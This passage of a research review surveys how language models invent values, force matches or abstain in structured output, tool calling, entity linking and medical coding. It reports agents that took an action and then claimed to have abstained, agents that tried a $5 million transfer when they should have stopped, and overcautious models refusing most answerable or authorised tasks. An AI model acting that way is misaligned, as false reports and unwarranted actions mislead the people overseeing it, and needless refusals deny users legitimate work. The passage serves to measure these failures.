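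With ten trials per model, even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The instruction and the schema also conflicted, because no sentiment value satisfied both. The test therefore shows which of the two these models prioritize, and that an instruction that works when the model answers in prose can fail when a developer switches to structured output.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested a different conflict between the system prompt and the schema. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so they had to rely on the definitions supplied. The system prompt defined the categories correctly, while the schema's descriptions attached the same definitions to the wrong categories.

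| Model | Correct prompt alone | With wrong schema descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7% |

These figures are for models with reasoning turned off. Haiku's 7% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was following the wrong definitions. Yet Haiku most consistently refused to fill in PhantomFill's required form for social media posts. A model can evidently be strongly influenced by a schema's text and still refuse to fill it in, and a test of one tendency does not predict the other.

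Lin also added a required text field for reasoning before the category field. In the five configurations with room to improve, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when only the schema contained the definitions. Every message had a correct category, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a field would help models notice that no category fits.

In other experiments, instructions worked very well. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for planning changes to a genome, asked models for six quantities that only its own software could calculate. With a naive prompt, three models invented 97% to 100% of the values. With a coached prompt, two of them invented none. The third, Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion parameters, invented 2%, so even a very small model can leave a value out if the format allows it.

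*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested whether adding a structured record would encourage a model to disclose missing data. In 100 logs where a tool call was still pending, the model's prose omitted the problem 73 times. Two versions of the structured record made little difference, with 70 and 78 omissions, while the instruction "Be honest" reduced omissions to 9.

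### Enforcing a list that includes "None"

PhantomFill has no published replication, and its tests differ from matching in two important ways. A model that answers "insufficient evidence" is abstaining, while one that reports no match is making a claim about a catalogue. PhantomFill also has no near-miss candidates that a model could wrongly choose. Its strongest result rests on one commercial model, with small or medium-sized open models and two kinds of synthetic input for comparison.

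The closest independent test, *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), uses a matching task. Lee gave models a request and a list of ten tools. In 200 cases, one tool fitted the request. Another 200 cases repeated the same requests with ten different tools, leaving out the one that fitted. The prompt told the models to answer "None" if nothing applied. Using identical prompts, Lee compared free generation with constrained decoding that allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

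| Model, English requests | "None" when no tool fits, free | "None" when no tool fits, constrained | Right tool when one fits, free | Right tool when one fits, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

The first two columns of percentages are no-match recall. With the constraint, it fell by 9 to 30 percentage points, even though "None" was always available, while the models chose the right tool more often. A developer who tested only requests that a tool could meet would have seen nothing but improvement. The smallest and largest models lost almost nothing when the requests were in Korean, so the effect isn't universal. (For the 1.7B model, recall fell by 24.5 points in Korean.)

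Constrained decoding limits both which tokens the model may write and where the answer ends. To separate these effects, Lee added a third condition, in which the model could write anything but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered no-match recall by 20 points and restricting the model to listed answers raised it again by 19.5, so comparing only unconstrained and constrained decoding would have shown almost no change.

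The restriction did not improve the models' judgment. Compared with the one-line condition, it turned 698 wrong answers on no-match items into correct ones, but in 545 of these cases the earlier output had contained no readable answer. In an exploratory analysis, the restriction did the most damage when more than about 48% of the model's first-token probability was on answers that the decoder then blocked. The badge example, with 60% blocked, would fall in that range.

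These models are far smaller than the ones most companies would choose for an important task. Lee also notes that the prompts for no-match items included two worked examples with the answer "None", which probably inflated the scores in every condition. Still, an earlier English-language study by Jonggeun Lee and colleagues, which Lee cites, also found that an enum improved tool selection but made correct "None" answers less common.

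The answer format can also cause the opposite error, in which a model calls no tool even when one fits. Lee describes work by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a schema blocked the bracket that opens a tool call in the Qwen models' format, and the models stopped calling tools altogether.

Models can report low confidence in an answer they were pressed to give. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to rate pain from speech transcripts that held no information about it. When a prompt appealed to authority to press for a score, answers from Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 had a mean stated confidence of only 0.16 to 0.27. An enum with no confidence field would have discarded that warning. Gemini Flash and Llama 8B, by contrast, tended to invent scores with confidence. GPT-5.2's abstention rate dropped to 18% under one wording of the pressure but not under two others,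 so a test with a single prompt can mislead.

### How structured-output benchmarks treat missing data

Benchmarks for structured output could reveal forced fits only if some fields have no correct value and the scoring rewards a model for leaving those fields empty. Ferguson and colleagues' ExtractBench has a separate category for invented values, but its results combine these with other errors in an overall pass rate, so they don't show how often the models invented values.

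*A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), a different test also called ExtractBench, treats null and a missing field as the same answer and gives credit for either when the document contains no value. An invented value lowers precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall. This scoring gives a model a reason to leave a field blank, but it cannot distinguish a deliberate null from a field the model omitted by mistake.

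Ferguson and colleagues also repeated their experiment with the schemas enforced by the providers' own systems. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because these systems rejected some of the schemas. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that an unconstrained model can skip a difficult field or set it to null, while a strict grammar requires every mandatory field. They did not test that explanation separately.

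*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a forced fit the correct answer. The test, developed at Apple, has models extract data from about 1,800 images. When an image doesn't supply a value for a required field and the schema has no default, the prompt tells models to enter the first value of an enum, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field and "#" for text. It also tells them never to hallucinate values.

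Feng and colleagues used these rules to produce the reference answers too, so a model that follows them scores higher. If the company's list of controls began with "encrypted backups", a model following this prompt would link all 40 uncovered requirements to encrypted backups, and the benchmark would mark every link correct. A reader can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but "false" or the first control on the list looks like a real finding. They also built 114,000 training examples with the same method but without the human checks, and training on them improved a small model's scores. Models trained this way may learn to fill gaps with plausible values.

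*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) includes a schema for hospital discharge summaries whose clinical yes-or-no fields have a third value, "not_documented". The prompt forbids the model from answering "no" when the note doesn't mention the subject. Under SO-Bench's rules, by contrast, a note that never mentions kidney injury would produce the same entry as one that rules it out.

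Other benchmarks include no cases with missing data. Every message in *LLMStructBench* (2026) contains all the required information. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, also use only questions that the source can answer. They tested 21 models on 5,000 text records. Most outputs fit the schema almost perfectly, with a median of 97.5%, but 17% to 31% of the individual values were wrong. For example, a product's target market in one meeting transcript was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35.

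The upper end of that range partly reflects formatting failures, because an output that fails the schema gets zero for all its values. GPT-OSS-20B, which had the 31% error rate, failed the schema on 14% of records. Among models with more than 97% valid outputs, the error rate was 17% to 25%. Exact matching also inflates these rates, since it counts "United States" as wrong when the reference answer is "American". These errors are on questions that have an answer, like the 20 wrong links among the company's 160 matched requirements, so the rates don't measure forced fits.

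Singh and colleagues also compared enforced schemas with prompting for three models on 115 meeting transcripts. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. That is reassuring for pipelines where every field has an answer, but Lee's results show that performance on such items can improve even as no-match recall falls.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which has models transcribe Indian outpatient prescriptions, measures how often they leave a field blank when the doctor did. It also counts invented entries by severity, and none of its four models came close to zero for medications. Most of those errors were in the drug's generic name, which never appears on the prescription, so the model has to infer it from its own knowledge. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall,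 because it filled in more fields.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that reads each document twice, once with a prompt that asks for the value of a particular field and once with a prompt that asks for any relevant values in the document. If only the first reading produces a value, the system lowers its confidence in that value, however high the token probabilities are. In a compliance review, a control that a model names only when it has to fill in the field would also warrant lower confidence.

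## How often models and agents abstain when they should

Most broad benchmarks of abstention give the same credit for "I don't know", a clarifying question and an explanation of what is missing. A high score therefore shows that a model stops when it should, but not that it can explain what is missing. The test cases most similar to matching tasks are those in which an agent has no tool that fits the request.

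### Questions without a good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Others have a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer.

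A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for instance if the model says it doesn't know or points out what is missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified every response and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The datasets also contain answerable questions, which show how often a model abstains unnecessarily.

The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (recall) ranged from almost zero on one medical dataset to almost 100% on a set of questions that nobody can answer. Model size made little difference to average recall, which was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

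Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A larger reasoning budget made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further.

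That comparison covered only two pairs of models, but later studies found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to answering. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with 6,069 robot tasks, higher reasoning settings made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain.

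This seems to conflict with the MedQA experiment, where the two reasoning models handled the removal of the right option best. That is probably because the MedQA questions still contained everything needed to work out the answer and find that it wasn't listed. When a question lacks a fact, the model has nothing to check its options against and may supply the fact itself.

A model with high recall can also abstain on many questions it should answer. In the version of *AbstentionBench* in Inspect Evals, a collection from the UK's AI Security Institute, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 66% but a precision of only 54%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues had found precision generally high and therefore concentrated on recall. The re-run used only 2,104 questions, and the same small model both answered them and judged the answers, so neither figure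 is exact.

The newest scores come from the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, where abstention is one of five options and scoring needs no judge. Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across the eight models. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the option lists that included a right answer and about 74% of those that didn't. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was present. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant change.

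These changes may be small partly because the questions are obscure. A model that doesn't know the Arctic finding has the same reason to abstain whether or not the list contains it. Unlike Kim and Jung in their mathematics test, Wilcox and colleagues did not separate out the questions that each model could reliably answer.

### Flawed passages and incomplete medical cases

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in source passages or in the questions about them. It starts with 100 questions about single passages and 100 about sets of documents, all of which leading models could answer. Language models then rewrote the questions or passages to introduce six types of flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, at three strengths. The mildest versions remain answerable and serve as controls. An expert approved 93% of a sample of the single-passage items and 88%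 of a sample of the multi-document items.

A model must either answer or refuse with a code for its reason, and a refusal counts as correct only if the code is for the right flaw. On single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. Its lead is somewhat uncertain because the same model helped write and check the questions and judged the answers. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

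GPT-4o refused all but 4.3% of the flawed single-passage questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), another test of answering from documents, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of answerable questions and GPT-5 on 6.5%.

Scores on RefusalBench are low partly because a refusal counts as correct only if the model gives the right reason. One type of flaw is the wrong level of detail, as when a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries. On single passages with this flaw, models averaged only 8% correct. In 82% of cases they refused but gave "missing information" as the reason. A test that counted any refusal would have scored them at 94%. The distinction matters in a gap report because a company with evidence at the wrong level of detail has a different problem from one with no evidence.

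When a single passage lacked the necessary fact, models correctly refused to answer 88% of the time on average. With several documents, they correctly refused 29% of the time and answered anyway 57% of the time. A compliance review is more like the second test, because the reviewer has many documents that touch on a requirement without meeting it.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made four versions of each of about 2,000 medical exam questions, with and without an abstention option and with and without the most important clue. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the clue. A model abstains by selecting the abstention option, so scoring doesn't require a judge. The questions that keep the clue are the controls.

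The models rarely abstained, even when the clue needed to answer a question had been removed. On one of the two question sets, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to reason step by step, chose the option to abstain for 1.4% of intact questions and 3.0% of those without the clue. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose it for 14% of both, so removing the clue did not change how often it abstained.

Removing a clue doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that a doctor should abstain on 38. The tested Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 of the other 11.

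The prompt probably lowered these rates, because it told models that one of the options was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstention option increases abstention far more than removing information does. That is partly true by definition, since a model without the option cannot register an abstention.

### Agents with no suitable tool

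Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a prominent test of tool calling. Its irrelevance questions offer only tools that cannot meet the request. A response is correct if it contains no tool call, whether the model explains the problem or just replies in text. A model that never called a tool would get 100% on irrelevance, because other parts of the leaderboard separately score requests that a tool does fit.

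*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports an average irrelevance score of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open ones, so the open models called an irrelevant tool 37.5% of the time. The leading models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have newer successors.

Individual models vary much more than these averages suggest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives results for eight models. They scored 36% to 94% on the original irrelevance questions and 29% to 85% on the "live" questions, which were collected separately. All eight did worse on the live set.

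In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model trained on simulated tasks called the wrong tool when a request matched the tool's topic but not its function. Training on such near misses raised its irrelevance score from 75.0% to 89.6%.

Models seem to have become better at recognising when tools are missing. In *ToolBeHonest*, a 2024 test, models had to recognise tasks that they could not solve with the available tools, and *AgentAbstain* cites scores of only 37% to 45% for the leading models. *ToolBeHonest* used a fixed list of tools and didn't let the agent discover problems as it worked.

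*AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, where agents can do things like send emails or transfer money. The agent can go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that should make the agent stop. To pass the second task, the agent must avoid the critical action and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. A program checks the tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judges the final message. For tasks that only request information, GPT-5.4 alone decides whether the agent passes.

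*Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. The table shows the average result across 17 models for each of the eight reasons to stop.

| Reason to stop | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| The available tools cannot do the task | 67% |
| A critical tool fails | 56% |
| A risk emerges during the task | 55% |
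| The request lacks a necessary detail | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% |
| The request has conflicting constraints | 33% |
| The agent finds conflicting evidence | 28% |

Paired accuracy averaged 45.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. Models did best when no suitable tool was available, though Gemini passed 97% of those pairs and GPT-4o only 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped correctly in every one of those pairs where they also passed the normal task. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a model with a perfect record could still occasionally force a fit. Conflicting evidence was the hardest case, and an agent that audits controls will encounter it too.

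Skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at abstaining. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The tasks came in pairs, one of each kind, and within each model the correlation between passing one and passing the other averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining, while newer Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining. The correlation may understate what the two skills share, because wording that encourages an agent to act will help it on one half of a pair and hurt it on the other.

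In 17.8% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent avoided the wrong action but never clearly refused or asked for clarification, so a user would not be told about the gap. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action or gave the answer and then claimed to have abstained. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the payment failed only because there weren't enough simulated funds.

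### How agent benchmarks reward going ahead

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmarks reward agents for proceeding without the information or permission they need, an incentive they call *compliance bias*. In the database tasks of AgentBench, an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that checks first. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, extra checks use up some of the agent's limited steps. GAIA, a test for general assistants, scores only the final answer. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that some graders give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

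Zhu and colleagues found that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of conversations with users. This was higher than GPT-4o's score. Grading by outcome alone can evidently reward an agent for doing nothing as well as for guessing.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that in half of the BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations, one turn lacks a required tool or value. Under the task definition, the model should then ask or explain instead of calling a tool, but the scorer skips that turn. The simulated user follows a script and cannot answer questions, so a model that asks again on a later turn can fail the whole conversation.

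Liu and Han found 223 pairs in which the same request appears once with everything it needs and once with something missing. They recorded whether the model tried to change something, such as by placing an order. Always acting would score 50% on average, and so would never acting. Four of their seven models show the mismatch with the official scores:

| Model | Acted when nothing was missing | Held back when something was missing | Average | Official score on the incomplete items |
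|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best average but ranked sixth by official score. The averages of the top three models in the table are within the margin of error of each other, but their official scores differ by up to 26 points.

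Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt, telling it to act without asking questions. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories, but its decisions did not detectably improve. When a value was missing, the model tried to make a change 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. The opposite instruction improved Gemma 4 31B's decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. A developer who chose between prompts using this leaderboard would therefore pick the one that makes an agent guess.

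Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose reporting three rates together: how often an agent blocks hazardous actions, how often it completes safe ones, and how often it names the unmet condition when it blocks. The third rate measures something close to a gap report. They tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent lacked information, confirmation or permission, and 24 safe scenarios that supplied what was missing. Llama 3.1 8B blocked 51% of the hazardous actions and completed 92% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 62% of the hazardous actions and completed 29% of the safe ones.

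Adding a safety policy to the system prompt raised the share of hazardous actions GPT-4o blocked from 53% to 83%, but reduced the number of safe tasks it completed from 19 of 24 to one. In a test without safe controls, this would look like greater caution. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe excessive refusal as a second form of compliance bias, but an agent that turns down seven in ten authorised tasks has no general tendency to proceed. Their results are better evidence for reporting both rates than for the claim that every model is biased towards action.

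### Why these rates cannot be averaged

An average across these tests would depend heavily on how many of their items call for abstention. The share of such items in each test, given below, is also the score a system would get by always abstaining, if the test counted only whether abstention was the right decision.

| Test | Items that call for abstention |
|---|---|
| BFCL irrelevance questions | 100% |
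| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | 83% |
| RefusalBench, several documents | 70% |
| RefusalBench, single passages | 66.5% |
| *AgentAbstain* | 50% |
| Arctic science questions | 50% |

The share of items where a model should abstain also affects precision, the percentage of its abstentions that are right. If a model abstains on 60% of the items where it should and 10% of those where it shouldn't, its precision is 86% on an evenly split test but only 60% on the company's 200 security requirements.

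The wrong options also differ in difficulty, even within one leaderboard. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 240 ordinary irrelevance questions and 884 live ones. One model in the Apertus report scored 65.4% on the ordinary questions and 39.5% on the live ones. With these question counts, its average would be 52% if the two sets had equal weight and 45% if each question had equal weight.

The prompt can matter even more. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions with images. The model handled 1.2% of unanswerable items correctly with a standard instruction about abstaining and 41.7% with a more extreme one. Its accuracy on answerable items hardly changed, at 60.7% and 59.7%. Anyone who tested only the standard instruction would have concluded that the model almost never recognises an unanswerable question.

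## Matching text to real catalogues of codes, entities and fields

Entity linking matches names in text to entries in a catalogue, often Wikipedia. The Text Analysis Conference, a series of shared evaluations, has included names with no matching entry (NIL) since 2009. In its 2011 test, 1,126 of the 2,250 names were NIL.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, give the example of a 1996 news report by a journalist called Peter Blackburn. Wikipedia had entries for a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name, but none for the journalist. A system that always picks a candidate would attribute the report to one of those three.

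### Four ways to predict a missing entry

Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Entity Linking*, treat NIL prediction as classification with a reject option and list four common methods:

- **An empty candidate list.** If the search finds no entry for a name, the system answers NIL. This wouldn't work for Peter Blackburn, because the search finds three entries. It also turns some search failures into false no-matches.
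- **A score threshold.** The system answers NIL if the best candidate scores too low.
- **A NIL entry among the candidates.** The system scores NIL like any other candidate and chooses it if it comes first. "None of the above" does the same job in a prompt.
- **A separate classifier.** After the ranking, a second model looks at the top candidate, its score and other clues, and decides whether to link. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) uses this method on chat messages from criminal investigations, where Wikipedia has no entry for most of the people involved.

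How well a threshold works depends on what its score measures. In *USFD at KBP 2011*, Burman, Jayapal and colleagues (2012) tried two thresholds, both chosen on 2010 training data. One accepted the top candidate if its search score was high enough, and it made the right decision between linking and NIL (no match) for 72% of the 2011 names. The other accepted the top candidate if it was far enough ahead of the runner-up. It was right for only 53%, compared with 50% for answering NIL every time. A narrow lead can mean that both candidates fit well and the name is ambiguous, or that neither fits and the entity may be new.

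The best threshold also depends on how often the correct entry is missing (NIL), as Bayes' rule predicts. *DELICATE* (2025), a system for linking names in texts from different periods, needed very different thresholds on two datasets, and the threshold was higher where NIL was more common. Letting a language model decide on NIL instead of using a threshold substantially improved results on datasets with many NIL items.

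A language model can decide whether nothing matches (NIL) in answer to a separate question or while choosing a candidate. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) found that a separate question generally raised NIL recall, because models that did both at once tended to pick an existing candidate. On a dataset where NIL was rare, however, the separate question produced too many false no-matches. Even the best setups on that dataset had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.13 to 0.17 for NIL.

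### Training data needs items without a match

Zhu and colleagues point out that linkers built on pretrained language models generally treat every name as having an entry. To test this assumption, they built a dataset of 9,924 items from Wikipedia, a third of them NIL. Some of the NIL items are missing entities, like the journalist, but most are phrases that don't name an entity. In a passage about Hinduism, for example, "the householder" means a stage of life, but the candidates are a film and a novel called *The Householder*. Similarly, in compliance work, a sentence that only introduces the next chapter of a regulation needs no control, so it doesn't belong in the gap report.

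When Zhu and colleagues trained their models without any NIL examples, accuracy on NIL items fell sharply. Including a quarter of the available non-entity phrases in the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. Further examples made little difference to models that read the item and the candidate together, but kept helping models that encode them separately. These were small models trained specifically for linking, so the result is most relevant to a company that trains its own matcher.

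The models were also tested on AIDA, an older dataset of news reports. BLINK, a widely used linker, was right for 83% of the items that had an entry and 45% of the NIL items, which had none. Its overall accuracy was still 80%, because only about 9% of the test items were NIL.

Adding type information, such as whether a name refers to a person or a film, raised BLINK's NIL accuracy on AIDA from 45% to 59%. One text in the newer dataset mentions *Home Before Dark*, a 1997 film. Wikipedia had an entry for an album with that title but none for the film, and three of the four versions tested linked the film to the album. The fourth, which used type information and read the text and the candidate together, answered NIL.

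NIL labels can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 NIL labels in AIDA and found that 50 of the names did have an entry, including "EU" and "Reuters". A model that correctly linked "EU" to the European Union would lose a point. These 50 errors are 17% of the sample, although the paper's main text puts the error rate at about 10%.

### Invented codes and wrong codes

When a language model matches text to medical codes, it can also write a code that doesn't exist. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models map phrases in hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. The test set had 68 summaries with 24,087 coded phrases. All three models now have successors.

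In three versions of the task, the models wrote codes from memory. In a fourth, a search returned the five SNOMED CT entries whose names were most similar to each phrase, and the models chose among them. In the table, an invented code is one that isn't in the March 2025 US release.

| Model | Invented, share of all codes, from memory | Invented, share of distinct codes, from memory | Invented, five candidates | Precision, five candidates |
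|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% to 14% | 19% to 38% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% to 14% | 25% to 42% | 0.003% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% to 19% | 35% to 55% | 0.003% | 20% |

Born and colleagues say in their conclusion that at least 20% and sometimes nearly 55% of the codes don't exist. Those figures count each distinct code once, however often the model used it. Of all the codes the model wrote, including repeats, 11% to 19% didn't exist.

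Choosing from five candidates almost eliminated invented codes, but about four in five links were still wrong according to the test's reference annotations. In one summary, "oriented x1" means that the patient was oriented in only one respect. Linking it to the SNOMED CT code for "oriented to person, time and place" would be wrong, but the link would pass any check that the code exists.

Many of the wrong codes were probably near misses. With the five candidates, Opus scored 15% when only exact codes counted and 45% when Born and colleagues also gave partial credit for codes with similar names. Some of that increase is automatic, since even unrelated medical names have some similarity.

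Checking that a code exists does little to show that it is correct. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the codes of 48 medications without letting it look them up. Five of the codes it gave didn't exist, and the other 43 existed but didn't match the names the model gave with them.

### Why the SNOMED CT study doesn't show forced choice

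The prompt allowed the model to answer "000000000" if none of the five candidates was appropriate, so a forced choice doesn't seem to explain the low precision. That number isn't a SNOMED CT code, yet each model was counted as inventing at most one code. Either the models almost never gave that answer, or the researchers left it out of the count.

Only one of the three prompts for writing codes from memory also offered this option. The tasks differed in other ways too, such as whether the model had to find the phrases itself or count character positions, so no comparison isolates the effect of the escape option. The precision figure also combines several kinds of error. The search may have missed the right code, or the model may have picked the wrong one from a list that contained it.

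All three models had higher exact-code scores with the candidate list. Opus, for instance, rose from 9% to 15%. One version without a list had a precision of 68% to 72%, but this doesn't show that the list made matching worse, because the figure seems to measure whether the model found the right phrases, not whether it gave them the right codes. One sign of this is that Opus had a recall of 55% in that version, although it got only 45% of codes right when it was given every phrase.

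Born and colleagues tested whether the models invented codes because they had nothing suitable to choose. They took the 100 phrases that most often drew invented codes from each model. A real code appeared somewhere in the reference annotations for 50% to 81% of these phrases when the models chose the phrases themselves, and for all of them when the researchers supplied the phrases.

Many were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, a measure of the size of red blood cells. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave MCV its correct code from LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests, instead of one from SNOMED CT. In cases like these, a correct entry exists but the model fails to produce it, so it could honestly have abstained but would have been wrong to report "no match".

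Not all of the remaining phrases are no-match items either. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin had no code in the reference annotations because the test excluded medicines.

All seven researchers work at Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system. They re-annotated the test set with their own software, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove links it judged wrong. They acknowledge that this favors their product and don't treat its score as a fair comparison. This annotation method may also lower the other systems' precision, because a defensible code counts as wrong if Emtelligent's software chose a different one. The invented-code rates are more reliable, since checking whether a code exists requires only the official release.

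### Coding pipelines that can leave an item blank

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, used a coding pipeline that doesn't have to produce a code. They were building records of fictional patients from medical exam questions. A language model, Kimi 2.5, extracted 53,746 mentions of diagnoses and suggested codes from ICD-10-CM, the US catalogue of diagnoses. A program then went through these steps in order:

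| Step | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Accept the suggested code if the official table lists it as billable | 83.2% |
| Otherwise, look for an exact match to the diagnosis name | 0.2% |
| Otherwise, accept the most similar name if its similarity is at least 0.70 | 4.3% |
| Otherwise, keep the suggested code but flag it as unvalidated | 7.3% |
| Otherwise, leave the diagnosis uncoded | 5.0% |

This design keeps doubtful codes visible, but it doesn't check every match. The first step confirms only that the code exists, so a real code for the wrong disease passes. Text similarity can also mislead. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" differ in one character out of 24, which gives a similarity of about 0.96 on a common measure. If a catalogue contained only one of them, the third step would link the other to it.

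The fourth step keeps any code that the model suggested, so a diagnosis presumably stays blank only when the model suggested nothing and the name searches failed. ICD-10-CM may still contain that diagnosis. In HL7's terms, the diagnosis is unmapped, which is different from having no target.

A low coverage figure can be correct. The pipeline found LOINC codes for only 28.9% of laboratory findings. Park and colleagues explain that most of the rest are findings such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", which SNOMED CT includes but LOINC doesn't list as a test. A looser threshold might have raised the figure by linking such findings to individual tests.

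For SNOMED CT, the pipeline discarded the model's suggested codes and searched for matches itself. Its last step accepted the entry with the most similar meaning if the similarity was at least 0.65 for findings or 0.70 for diagnoses. The pipeline assigned SNOMED CT codes to 97.5% of findings and 88.0% of diagnoses, but those percentages don't measure whether the codes were correct.

Human coders sometimes use a broader entry when no exact one exists. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) describes how experts mapped health records to OMOP, a common format for medical research data. OMOP had no entry for a particular multiple sclerosis score, so they used the general entry for a severity score and added a second entry for multiple sclerosis. They did this only when the broader entry still captured the clinical meaning, and they acknowledge that some detail was lost. A model that picks a broader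 code without saying so may produce the same link, but readers would not know that the match is partial.

Some evaluations penalize answering that nothing matches. Ahn and colleagues compared their system, which can search the OMOP vocabulary, with human experts on 150 terms. One of their measures, "retrieval success", counts any valid code as a success, even an irrelevant one, and counts "no mapping found" as a failure. The system scored 100%, while the experts scored 94.7% because they had left eight terms without a code.

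The researchers describe the system's codes for those eight terms as valid mappings. However, they compared clinical relevance only for the 142 terms that both the system and the experts had mapped, so the results don't show whether the eight codes were good matches or forced fits. On those 142 terms, 8.5% of the system's codes were completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the experts' codes.

### Matching columns between databases

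Schema matching links columns in one database to columns with the same meaning in another. As with links between software requirements and code, most possible pairs don't match. Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024), in *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, compared tables from a hospital database with tables in OMOP. Of 1,839 pairs of columns, 49 matched, so a program that rejected every pair would be right 97% of the time but miss all 49 matches.

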